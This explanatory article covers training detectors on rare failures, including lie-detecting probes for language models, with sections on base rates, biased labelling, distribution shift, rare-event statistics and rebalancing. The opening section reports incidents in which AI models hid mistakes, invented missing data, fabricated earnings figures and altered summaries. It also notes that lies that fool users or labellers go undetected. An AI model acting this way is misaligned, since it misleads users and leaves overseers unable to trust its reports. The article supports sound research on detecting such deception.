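# Training detectors on rare failures: class imbalance, hard negatives and new kinds of deception

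## What does it mean to train a detector on rare failures?

A detector is a program that flags cases that need a closer look and lets the rest through. Banks run detectors on card payments, social media platforms run them on news stories, and developers of language models have begun to build them to catch lies told by the models. Engineers usually build a detector with machine learning. They collect past cases, label each as a failure (something the detector should flag) or an ordinary case, and fit a model that separates the two. But failures are rare, and people have noticed only some of them.

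A bank might handle several million payments a month and have a few hundred that its investigators have confirmed as fraud. An AI developer is worse off, since it may have millions of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but only a dozen in which staff have established that the model lied. Such small numbers are realistic. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported on six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, a model in training added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another, an internal model could not find some earnings figures and made them up. One of the six incidents covered 27 altered summaries, but these were all instances of the same kind of failure.

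Both organisations face class imbalance: a training set in which one class, here the failures, is far smaller than the other.

### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

A detector gives each case a score, which should be higher for cases that are more likely to be failures. It flags every case that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of failures that the detector flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either number but never reduce it, so neither means much alone. For example, a detector that flags every case has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

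Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, aim for the highest recall possible while keeping the false positive rate under a fixed cap. They score ordinary cases from a validation set and set the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. With a cap of 0.1% and 100,000 ordinary cases, that share is 100 cases. Setting the threshold this way requires no failures, but measuring recall does, and with a dozen failures in the test, each one changes the result by about eight percentage points. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, instead fix recall at levels between 60% and 99% and report the false positive rate at each level.

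The person who reads the alarms cares about precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are failures. Suppose a million cases contain 1,000 failures, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 900 failures, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary cases, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the total at a million cases.

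| Failures among the cases | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Catching every last failure barely helps precision, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold lifts it from 8% to 47%. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds:

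odds that a flagged case is a failure = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (failures ÷ ordinary cases)

In the first row, the odds that an alarm is real are 90 × 1/999, or about 1 to 11. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to about the product of the recall and the base rate, and that product is 0.09% here.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument for computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates it and says that researchers still have no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. The last row of the table shows how the mistake gets into published figures. The detector with 8% precision in the first row scores 99% when a researcher tests it on equal numbers of failures and ordinary cases. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, can also mislead, because a detector that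 never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one case in a thousand is a failure.

Many studies on this subject report AUC (area under the curve), also written AUROC. It is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random ordinary case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary cases score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold changes.

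AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases without requiring a choice of threshold, which is why Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, prefer it to accuracy. But AUC does not take the base rate into account. The detector in the first row of the table must have a high AUC, at least 0.89 and probably about 0.95, yet eleven out of twelve of its alarms are false. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, advise researchers who study rare events to report precision and recall, and to compute AUC only over false positive rates that would be tolerable in practice. They add that precision is also misleading if failures are more common in the test set than in the real world.

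### Why the known failures are a selected sample

A surfaced failure is one that somebody noticed and labelled, so that engineers can train a detector on it. Failures surface through existing checks, victims' complaints or luck, and each of these favours some failures over others. A bank learns of many frauds only when a customer disputes a charge, so its labels come late and leave out frauds that nobody disputed.

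AI developers have the same problem with different causes. One method that OpenAI has described uses AI judges to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then check whether the model did something wrong there. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy people, but it can miss successful lies, because a user who believes a lie has no reason to be annoyed. Another common method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and label a response deceptive if the reasoning states an intent to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that this labels deceptive responses "benign" whenever the reasoning doesn't state the intent. Some failures surface only when people use the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)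 reports that staff found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a long-running model, after the company's tests before deployment had missed them.

Statisticians have a formal description of this. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some failures carry a label and everything else carries none. They write e(x) for the probability that a failure with features x gets a label, and call it the propensity score. If f₊(x) is the distribution of all failures and c is the overall share that gets a label, then the labelled failures follow

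f_labelled(x) = (e(x) ÷ c) × f₊(x)

Many methods assume that e(x) is the same for every failure, which would make the labelled failures a fair sample. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most such data breaks this assumption, for instance because people label the failures that are easier to obtain or more obvious. The assumption looks especially weak for deception, since a good deception resembles an ordinary case.

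Suppose a bank suffers 1,000 frauds, of which 800 are clumsy and have a 50% chance of surfacing, while 200 are well hidden and have a 2% chance. The bank would expect to find 400 clumsy frauds and 4 well-hidden ones, so the well-hidden kind would be a fifth of all fraud but only about 1% of the training failures. If the trained detector flags 95% of clumsy frauds and 10% of well-hidden ones, its recall would be 94% on surfaced frauds but 78% on all frauds. If some kind of fraud never surfaces, collecting more labels in the same way will never supply an example of it.

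The other 196 hidden frauds are among the payments that the bank treats as ordinary, so training on them makes the detector more likely to let similar payments through.

The label can also be in doubt, more so for lies than for payments. A false statement is a lie only if the model "knows" better, which nobody can look up. Hopkins and colleagues ask a model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure to deceive. They treat a contradiction as a candidate lie, which another model then reviews. Smith and colleagues argue that even a contradiction may be weak evidence of a lie, because the prompt can change what the model believes, or the model may be playing a role.

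### Hard negatives and adversarial training

Most ordinary cases are easy. Any reasonable fraud detector will score a weekly supermarket payment of the usual amount near zero, and adding a million more like it to the test only increases the denominator of the false positive rate. False alarms come mainly from hard negatives, which are ordinary cases that look like failures and that a detector tends to flag, such as a customer buying expensive electronics on the first day of a holiday abroad. For a lie detector, hard negatives include a model's honest mistakes and truthful answers about how confidence tricks work. Precision depends strongly on the false positive rate, so much of a detector's usefulness depends on how it scores hard negatives.

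An adversarial example is a case that somebody made or chose because the current detector gets it wrong. It can be a hard negative that the detector flags or a failure that it misses. Training on such cases is called adversarial training, but the term has two easily confused uses.

In research on image classifiers it usually means defence against tiny changes to an input. An attacker takes a photograph x and adds a perturbation δ, small enough that a person would still give the picture the same label, chosen to make the classifier err. The defender trains on the worst such change, minimising the average over photographs of

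max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

where y is the correct label and ε caps the size of the change. Nobody has to relabel anything, because the cap is supposed to guarantee that y still holds.

In the broader sense, used from here on, adversarial training is a loop. Engineers train a detector, and then people or programs search for cases it gets wrong, with no limit on how far those cases may differ from the existing ones. Someone checks the true label of each case found, and the engineers add these cases to the training set, retrain the detector and start the search again. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes this general form for settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Unlike the image version, the loop assumes that someone can recognise a failure on inspection, even if checking every case in use would take too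 much work, and that the search reaches the kinds of failure that matter. If a lie fools the labeller, it is either added to the training set with the wrong label or left out.

### When the cases change

A detector's test results hold for cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a detector was trained on and those it is later used on. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) divides it by what changes: how common each class is, what the inputs look like, or which label an input should get.

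Label shift is a change in how common failures are. If fraud becomes rarer but looks the same as before, recall and the false positive rate stay the same and only precision falls. At a 0.1% false positive rate and 90% recall, precision falls from 47% to 8% when the base rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Arp and colleagues note that attackers can cause this kind of shift by changing how they behave.

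Covariate shift is a change in what cases look like while the rule for labelling them stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where a cat still counts as a cat. Most new kinds of deception are examples of covariate shift. A new type of invoice scam, for instance, would have counted as fraud all along, but the detector has no examples of it. The gap between surfaced and hidden failures is also a covariate shift, so a detector can face one on its first day of use, before any fraudster has adapted to the detector.

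Concept shift is a change in what counts as a failure. A bank may decide to count a payment as fraud if the customer was tricked into approving it, or a developer may decide to count flattering agreement with a user's error as a lie. The same input then needs a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest shift for any learning method, because the old data can't reveal the new rule. Somebody has to supply that information, possibly as new labelled examples.

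Real changes are rarely so easy to separate. In *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) list fraud patterns that return every Black Friday as a form of concept drift, their term for a changing relationship between inputs and labels. But one could also describe the shopping season as a change in how common fraud is, or in what payments as a whole look like.

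### Probes, and whose lies they learn from

Some lie detectors read only the text of a conversation. Others use a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Training the probe leaves the language model itself unchanged. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score is

σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues take h from the middle layer, at the last piece of text in the model's response. In a large model h has thousands of entries, so a developer with a dozen confirmed lies has far more weights to set than lies to set them with. Smith and colleagues add a condition that no amount of data removes: for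 a probe to work on new lies, something in the activations has to recur from one lie to the next, and whether it does is an empirical question.

It also matters who wrote the lies. On-policy lies are ones the tested model produced itself, while off-policy lies are text by a person or another model that the tested model only processes. Off-policy lies are much easier to collect in bulk, but Hollinsworth and colleagues worry that a model's activations may differ between producing a lie and reproducing someone else's words, so a probe could learn the wrong thing. The line between the two is not sharp. As a substitute for off-policy data, they prompted the model to write lies and then filtered them, and they concede that this is not strictly on-policy. A developer's dozen confirmed lies are also on-policy only for the model that told them, so they become off-policy data when a successor replaces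 that model.

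## How much can a detector learn from a handful of failures?

A developer with a dozen confirmed lies and a million ordinary transcripts has roughly a dozen cases' worth of information about how the two differ. Adding ordinary transcripts helps only up to a limit, which statisticians have worked out for a large class of detectors. Their theory is exact only with far more than a dozen failures, but experiments on probes with one to ten failures provide some evidence about smaller samples.

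### The number of failures limits the accuracy

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, study detectors that estimate the probability p that a case with features x is a failure. They work with the log odds, which is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

log odds of failure = α + f(x; β)

The constant α sets how common failures are overall. The function f raises or lowers the odds of failure based on the case's features, and β stands for the parameters learned in training. If f is a weighted sum of the features, the model is a logistic regression, like the linear probe described earlier. But f can also be a neural network.

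If the base rate stays fixed as the data grows, the error in an estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of cases, which is misleading when nearly all of them are ordinary. Wang and colleagues instead let α fall without limit as the data grows, while β stays the same. Failures then become an ever smaller share of the cases, although their number, N₁, still rises. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the gap between the estimated and true parameters, multiplied by √N₁, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed variance. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₁, so halving it takes four times as many failures, regardless of the total number of cases.

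Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, had already proved this for logistic regression and checked it by simulation. The smallest simulated data sets had 1,000 cases with about 20 failures, and the largest had a million cases with about 160. The typical error in the estimated slope, whose true value was 1, fell from about 0.25 to 0.08. That is a factor of three, close to the 2.8 (√8) expected from eight times as many failures. If every case had counted equally, a thousand times as much data would have cut the error by a factor of about 32.

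### How many ordinary cases are enough?

Since the failures limit the accuracy, engineers can throw away many of the ordinary cases and save computing time. Theorem 2 gives the cost of doing so. Suppose they keep every failure and a random sample of the ordinary cases, and give each sampled case extra weight to stand in for the discarded ones. The variance of the estimate then has two parts:

variance = variance with all ordinary cases + variance from sampling

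The second part is proportional to the ratio of failures to ordinary cases in the reduced training set. Engineers can discard most of the ordinary cases and it will still vanish, as long as those left vastly outnumber the failures. If they keep only as many ordinary cases as failures, it remains however large the original data set was.

The simplest case is β = 0, in which the features carry no information and failures look just like ordinary cases. With k ordinary cases for each failure, Theorem 2 reduces to

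variance = (1 + 1/k) × variance with unlimited ordinary cases

The estimate depends on the gap between two averages, one over the failures and one over the ordinary cases. If there are n failures and kn ordinary cases, and a feature has variance s² in both groups, the first average has variance s²/n and the second has variance s²/(kn). The gap therefore has variance (s²/n)(1 + 1/k). Adding ordinary cases increases k, which can at most remove the second term and leave s²/n.

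A balanced training set, with k = 1, therefore has twice the variance that unlimited ordinary cases would give. The variance is 25% above that minimum with four ordinary cases per failure, 10% above with ten and 1% above with a hundred. In this simple case, replacing a balanced set with unlimited ordinary cases reduces the variance exactly as much as doubling the number of failures and keeping the set balanced.

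Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to decide how many healthy people ("controls") to compare with each patient, and their rule of thumb is that having more than four adds little. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, show that this rule fails when researchers require very strong evidence, as in genome-wide searches. In one of their examples, the chance of detecting a real association is 20% with one control per patient, 65% with four, 78% with ten and 84% with fifty. Their calculation assumes small effects, which corresponds to β being close to zero.

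A detector is only useful if β is well away from zero, and then it needs more ordinary cases. Take a single feature that follows a bell curve among ordinary cases, and suppose failures follow the same curve shifted up by z standard deviations. Theorem 2 then multiplies the variance of the slope by

1 + (1 + z²) × e^(z²) ÷ k

At z = 1 this is 1 + 5.4/k, so a balanced set has more than six times the variance that unlimited ordinary cases would give, and a set with ten ordinary cases per failure still has 54% more. At z = 2, reducing the excess to 10% takes about 2,700 ordinary cases per failure. The detector learns most from ordinary cases that look like failures, and a small random sample contains few of them. Correcting the log odds instead of weighting the cases reduces this loss but does not eliminate it. In Wang's simulations with z = 1 and about 400 failures, the loss was clear with equal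 numbers of failures and ordinary cases, and almost disappeared with about 25 ordinary cases per failure.

These figures describe errors in the parameters, not in detection. With one feature, a slope twice as steep as it should be still ranks every case in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. With many features, the errors also change the features' relative weights, which changes the ranking.

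### Why five failures are not a large sample

Both theorems rest on assumptions that a developer with five failures can't meet. The number of failures has to grow without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. The function f must have the right form, and no feature may be redundant. Failures also have to stay rare even among the most suspicious cases, because β stays fixed while α falls. Wang and colleagues illustrate this condition with car crashes. Phoning while driving makes a crash much more likely, but most such calls still end without one, so the theory applies. It doesn't apply to COVID-19 infection among people who live with an infected relative, since many of them will catch it. A very good fraud detector resembles the COVID-19 example, because the payments it flags are probably fraudulent. Agassi, Keret and Gorfine (2024), in *Mastering Rare Event Analysis*, also object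 to assuming that the failure rate shrinks as data accumulates, and they base their own method on a small but constant rate.

A different limit is closer to the developer's position. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, extend a result that Art Owen published in 2007, in which the number of failures stays fixed and only the ordinary cases grow without limit. The fitted slope then depends on the failures only through their average, x̄. For a feature that follows a bell curve among ordinary cases, with mean μ and variance σ², it approaches

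β = (x̄ − μ) ÷ σ²

The spread of the failures around their average makes no difference. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends this result from logistic regression to a broad class of linear classifiers.

So with five failures and unlimited ordinary cases, a linear detector learns about the failures only through their average. If the failures vary as much as ordinary cases do, that average has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations (1 ÷ √5) in every feature, and adding ordinary cases doesn't reduce it. The average may also resemble none of the failures. If three of the five are frauds using fake invoices and two are frauds using stolen cards, their average may lie between the two kinds and resemble neither.

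Goldman and Zhang's result requires that ordinary cases surround the failures' average on all sides. With thousands of features and few cases, this condition usually fails because some boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Chang (2026) explains in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that once a boundary separates the training cases, making all the weights larger always improves the fit. Logistic regression therefore has no finite solution, and its probabilities drift towards zero and one. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ridge regression, for example, subtracts (λ/2)‖β‖² from the measure of fit, which guarantees a finite answer. But that answer depends on the penalty λ as well as on the data, and a developer with five failures has too few to set any aside for choosing λ.

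A common rule in medical statistics requires at least ten failures per variable. By that rule, a dozen confirmed lies would support only one variable, and a probe with 4,000 weights would need 40,000 lies. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* endorses the rule and contrasts it with a machine learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors using 222 suicides. However, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, point out that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported the rule. Their own simulations suggest that the problems caused by having few failures also depend on other factors, such as the total sample size. We therefore cannot use a formula to predict how well a regularised probe will do with five failures.

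### Experiments with one to ten failures

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on very few failures and compared two kinds of training set. The balanced sets had as many ordinary cases as failures, while the imbalanced sets had all the ordinary cases available.

Their first task was spam detection. The language model Gemma-2-9b read emails from the Enron-Spam collection, and the probes used its activations after layer 20. People wrote all the emails, so these failures were off-policy. The imbalanced sets had 1,750 ordinary emails. The second task was detecting dishonesty. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own earlier answers, and the probes used its activations after layer 50. These lies were on-policy. The imbalanced sets had 340 honest answers.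 In both tasks, the researchers kept only cases where the language model gave the right answer when asked directly, so that a probe wouldn't simply learn to detect the model's mistakes.

They tried several kinds of probe, from linear probes to attention probes that learn which parts of the text to weigh most, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. The linear probes used a ridge penalty and gave the rare class extra weight. For the main results, the researchers fixed the settings in advance, reasoning that a developer with only a handful of failures has none to spare for tuning.

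The table shows how much better imbalanced training did than balanced training, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%. The SMS rows are for probes trained on email and tested on text messages.

| Test | Failures in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
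| Dishonesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With one to ten failures, the additional ordinary cases clearly helped on the tasks the probes had trained for. In the email test, they let the probes catch about nine more spam messages in every hundred. With 50 to 150 failures, the gain in AUC almost disappeared.

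This fits the simple case of the theory, although the theory doesn't strictly cover regularised probes. With five failures, going from 5 to 1,750 ordinary cases halves the variance, from 0.40 to 0.20 in units of s². With 100 failures, going from 100 to 1,750 ordinary cases also nearly halves it, from 0.020 to 0.011, but the absolute reduction is about twenty times smaller.

But recall on dishonesty still improved, by 0.034 with few failures and 0.041 with many. Recall at a low false positive rate depends on the few highest-scoring ordinary cases, and AUC is a poor guide to those. In a different setting, *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when its threshold allowed 1% false positives on neutral turns. It caught 56.8% when the threshold allowed 2%. Tyagi and Heimersheim's gain of about 0.05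 in AUC could therefore correspond to a large or very small gain in recall at a low false positive rate. They also tested on equal numbers of failures and ordinary cases, so their results don't reflect the low precision that comes with a low base rate.

One weakness is that the results are for the five best of the thirteen probe designs, and a developer with three confirmed lies could not tell which five those were. Averaging over ten random splits also hides how much the results vary with the examples drawn, and a developer would have only one set of examples.

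The results are less encouraging for SMS spam, which is a mild covariate shift from email. When failures were scarce, the extra ordinary emails slightly raised AUC but lowered recall. With more failures, they lowered both. Tyagi and Heimersheim call these results inconclusive. One possible explanation is that a probe trained on 1,750 ordinary emails learns a lot about Enron's correspondence, which doesn't help it classify text messages and may make it less accurate.

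The researchers repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 language models of different sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, with five random splits each. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer failures to reach a given performance, especially when there were only one to ten failures. The trend was uneven, and on text messages, for example, some results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were better than those for the 4-billion one. The experiment only covered spam, but if the trend holds for lies, detecting them from a few failures could become easier as models grow.

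Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success in detecting spam, a simple concept for a modern language model, does not guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour. They tested few models and tasks, and read a single layer in each model. They also tried adding synthetic failures, with mixed results.

A small independent experiment, *testing few shot coup probes*, shows that a larger training set can also do worse. Its author instructed a Qwen2.5 model to add a hostile phrase to its answer whenever a trigger appeared, and counted these answers as real failures. The author also staged failures by adding the phrase to answers by hand. In one setting, the probes used only the first five tokens (pieces of text) of each answer. There, a probe trained on five real failures and five ordinary cases beat one trained on 626 cases, which included five real failures and 308 staged ones. The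 first five tokens of the staged answers were identical to those of ordinary answers but labelled differently, so the staged answers could only dilute the real failures. In other settings, the staged failures were enough for a perfect score. The result depended heavily on the layer and on which tokens the probe used.

### When the known failures are not typical

According to both the theorems and the probe experiments, ordinary cases are worth using in large numbers when failures are scarce, but they can't replace failures. Wang and colleagues assume that the failures in the training set are a fair sample of all failures. Tyagi and Heimersheim made the same assumption by drawing their training and test failures at random from the same collection, except in the SMS test, where the advantage in recall reversed.

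Surfaced failures are not a fair sample, and the rare-events model makes it easy to work out the consequence. Let e(x) again be the probability that somebody notices and labels a failure with features x. If the unlabelled failures stay among the ordinary cases, then the log odds that a case carries a failure label are approximately

α + f(x; β) + log e(x)

If e(x) is the same for all failures, the last term is a constant and does not affect the ranking. Otherwise the detector also learns which failures get noticed. In the earlier example, the bank notices 50% of clumsy frauds and 2% of well-hidden ones. This lowers the estimated log-odds of a hidden fraud by log(25), or 3.2, relative to a clumsy one, which cuts its relative odds by a factor of 25. Collecting more failures in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

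Even a representative sample of past lies may not include the next type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single probe for all types of deception improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after the fact improved it by 0.108. Its tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could achieve the larger gain in practice, provided they know in advance which type of deception to expect.

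## Do rebalancing and synthetic failures help?

Engineers who can't collect more failures often rebalance the training set, raising the share of failures in it by using the cases they already have or creating synthetic ones. Rebalancing usually has little effect on how a good detector ranks cases. It strongly affects the threshold and the stated probabilities, but engineers can often get the same benefit by moving the threshold.

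### How the methods work

Suppose a bank has 1,000 confirmed frauds and a million ordinary payments. To undersample, it keeps every fraud and discards ordinary payments at random until 1,000 remain. This makes training faster but adds variance to the estimates.

In oversampling, the bank keeps every ordinary payment and draws frauds at random, with repeats, until it has a million of them, so each fraud appears about a thousand times. Loss weighting avoids the copies. Training minimises a loss, which is a sum of penalties for badly scored cases, and the bank multiplies the penalty for each fraud by 1,000. *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) treats the two methods as equivalent in theory, but Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling for their linear probes.

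Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, proposed creating new failures instead of copying old ones. For each failure x, SMOTE finds the failures most similar to it, often the nearest five. It picks one of these neighbours, x′, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and adds the case

x_new = x + u(x′ − x)

SMOTE creates each new case on the straight line between two neighbouring real failures. The method is very popular, and Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, counted more than 100 variants. But it needs enough real failures to find neighbours. They had to drop three data sets with fewer than eight failures because SMOTE would not run on them. A developer with five confirmed lies could not use five neighbours, since each lie has only four.

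A newer method is to show a language model a few real failures and ask it to write more. Unlike SMOTE, this works directly on text.

### The log-odds correction

Undersampling distorts the stated probabilities by a known amount. Suppose the odds that a payment with features x is fraud are p ÷ (1 − p). If the bank keeps every fraud but only a fraction ρ of the ordinary payments, the odds in the training set rise to p ÷ (ρ(1 − p)). The detector learns these higher odds. To recover the true ones, the bank has to add log ρ, which is a negative number:

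true log odds = model's log odds + log ρ

This is the simplest case of a formula that Wang and colleagues give for rare events. In the bank's balanced set, ρ is 0.001 and log ρ is −6.9. An output of 50% means log odds of zero, so the corrected log odds are −6.9 and the corrected probability is about 0.1%, the bank's base rate. An output of 90% is corrected to about 0.9%, and 99% to about 9%. A payment is as likely to be fraud as not when the output is 99.9%.

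If the bank instead multiplies the loss on frauds by c, it has to subtract log c. In both cases the correction is the same for every payment, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. A threshold of 50% on the uncorrected outputs flags the same payments as a threshold of 0.1% on the corrected ones.

Random undersampling and loss weighting change only that constant if there is plenty of data and the model has the right form. With limited data, they can also change the weights on the features, and only a change in those weights can make the ranking better or worse.

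The correction matters more when sampling isn't uniform. If the bank keeps a payment with features x at rate π(x), it has to add log π(x), which varies from payment to payment. A bank that keeps more of the suspicious-looking ordinary payments and omits the correction will score suspicious payments too low relative to the rest.

### The case against rebalancing

The strongest evidence of harm comes from medicine, where doctors use the predicted probabilities themselves. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with leaving the data unchanged. The study simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, three to 24 features, and failures making up 1%, 10% or 30% of cases. For each situation, the researchers trained logistic regressions on 2,000 simulated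 data sets and tested them on 100,000 new cases.

Rebalancing did not systematically improve AUC. With 1% failures and a ridge penalty, it never raised the median AUC. Undersampling often reduced AUC, most of all when failures were rare, the training set was small and there were many features. With 2,500 cases, 1% failures and 24 features, undersampling left about 25 failures and 25 ordinary cases, and logistic regression without a penalty failed to converge.

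All three methods overstated the probability of failure. The median overstatement in log odds was at least 4.5 with 1% failures, 2.1 with 10% and 0.7 with 30%. The correction formula gives 4.6, 2.2 and 0.8 for a balanced training set, so nearly all of the overstatement was the constant shift expected from rebalancing. Refitting only the constant on the original data removed this overstatement. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the probabilities too extreme, which changing the constant can't correct.

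The researchers also used real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, a fifth of which were malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At a threshold of 50%, the standard model without rebalancing caught 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing raised the share of malignant tumours caught to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Both changes lowered the share of benign tumours cleared by about 20 percentage points.

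These results cover only logistic regression and failure rates of 1% or more. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested a wider range of models on 73 data sets where a strong model did not already have an AUC above 0.99. Rebalancing did not improve the average AUC of their strongest model, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. It was 0.889 without rebalancing and between 0.885 and 0.889 with it. Rebalancing raised the AUC of a single decision tree from 0.790 to as much as 0.808, still far below CatBoost's.

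### Why other studies favour rebalancing

Elor and Averbuch-Elor also measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which depends on the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 50%, CatBoost had an F1 of 0.444, and rebalancing raised it to between 0.520 and 0.529. Tuning the threshold on separate validation data, without any rebalancing, raised it to 0.532. Rebalancing therefore appears to help a lot if F1 is measured only at the fixed threshold, even though it shows no benefit in AUC.

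They think this explains much of the earlier enthusiasm. Most studies that measured F1 or similar metrics used a fixed threshold of 50%, and many tested only weak models such as single decision trees. Some also used the test data to choose SMOTE's settings. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor did the same, SMOTE seemed to help every model, though they suspect some of the gain was overfitting.

Loffredo and colleagues make a theoretical case for rebalancing by deriving how well a linear classifier performs when it has many features and a similar number of training examples. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of ordinary cases that the detector lets through. By this measure, the classifier does best when trained on equal numbers of failures and ordinary cases. When the imbalance is severe, the best way to equalize the numbers is to discard some ordinary cases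 and repeat some failures, rather than only discard ordinary cases.

But they compute balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold and report that imbalance mainly affects the classifier's constant. AUC doesn't depend on the constant, and in their analysis imbalance had fairly little effect on AUC, which was even highest when the classes weren't balanced. So their results don't contradict those of van den Goorbergh and colleagues. Either rebalancing or moving the threshold would have raised balanced accuracy in the tumour data too, from about 64% to about 74%.

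They draw opposite practical conclusions because Loffredo and colleagues consider AUC a poor measure, since it misses the damage to the constant. The objection is fair if nobody will adjust the threshold. But a developer who sets the threshold to allow a chosen false positive rate on ordinary cases, as described earlier, has already dealt with the problem.

### Detectors that fit their training data perfectly

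*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) studies detectors that separate their training cases perfectly, as probes with thousands of weights often do. Without regularisation, training then settles on the boundary with the widest margin, the one furthest from the nearest cases on either side. Repeating a failure doesn't move it closer to the boundary, so oversampling and loss weighting have little effect. SMOTE has the same problem with a linear detector, because each point it adds lies between two failures and is never closer to the boundary than both of them.

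Mor and Carmon find that undersampling helps here, as do margin adjustment and shifting the constant after training. Margin adjustment makes the detector place failures further from the boundary than ordinary cases. Shifting the constant amounts to moving the threshold.

The table applies the paper's formulas to five failures and 1,750 ordinary cases. It assumes that each class has its own distinguishing signal, both signals have a strength of 1 in the paper's units, and the detector is trained without a constant. The AUCs follow from the same assumptions.

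| Method | Failures missed | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45% | under 0.1% | above 0.999 |
| Undersampling to five ordinary cases | 5.7% | 5.7% | 0.987 |
| Margin adjustment | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.999 |
| Standard training, threshold moved | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | above 0.999 |

A detector trained the standard way misses nearly half of the failures, even though it ranks the cases almost perfectly. Undersampling cuts the miss rate to 5.7% but makes the ranking worse. Moving the decision threshold fixes the missed failures without discarding any training data.

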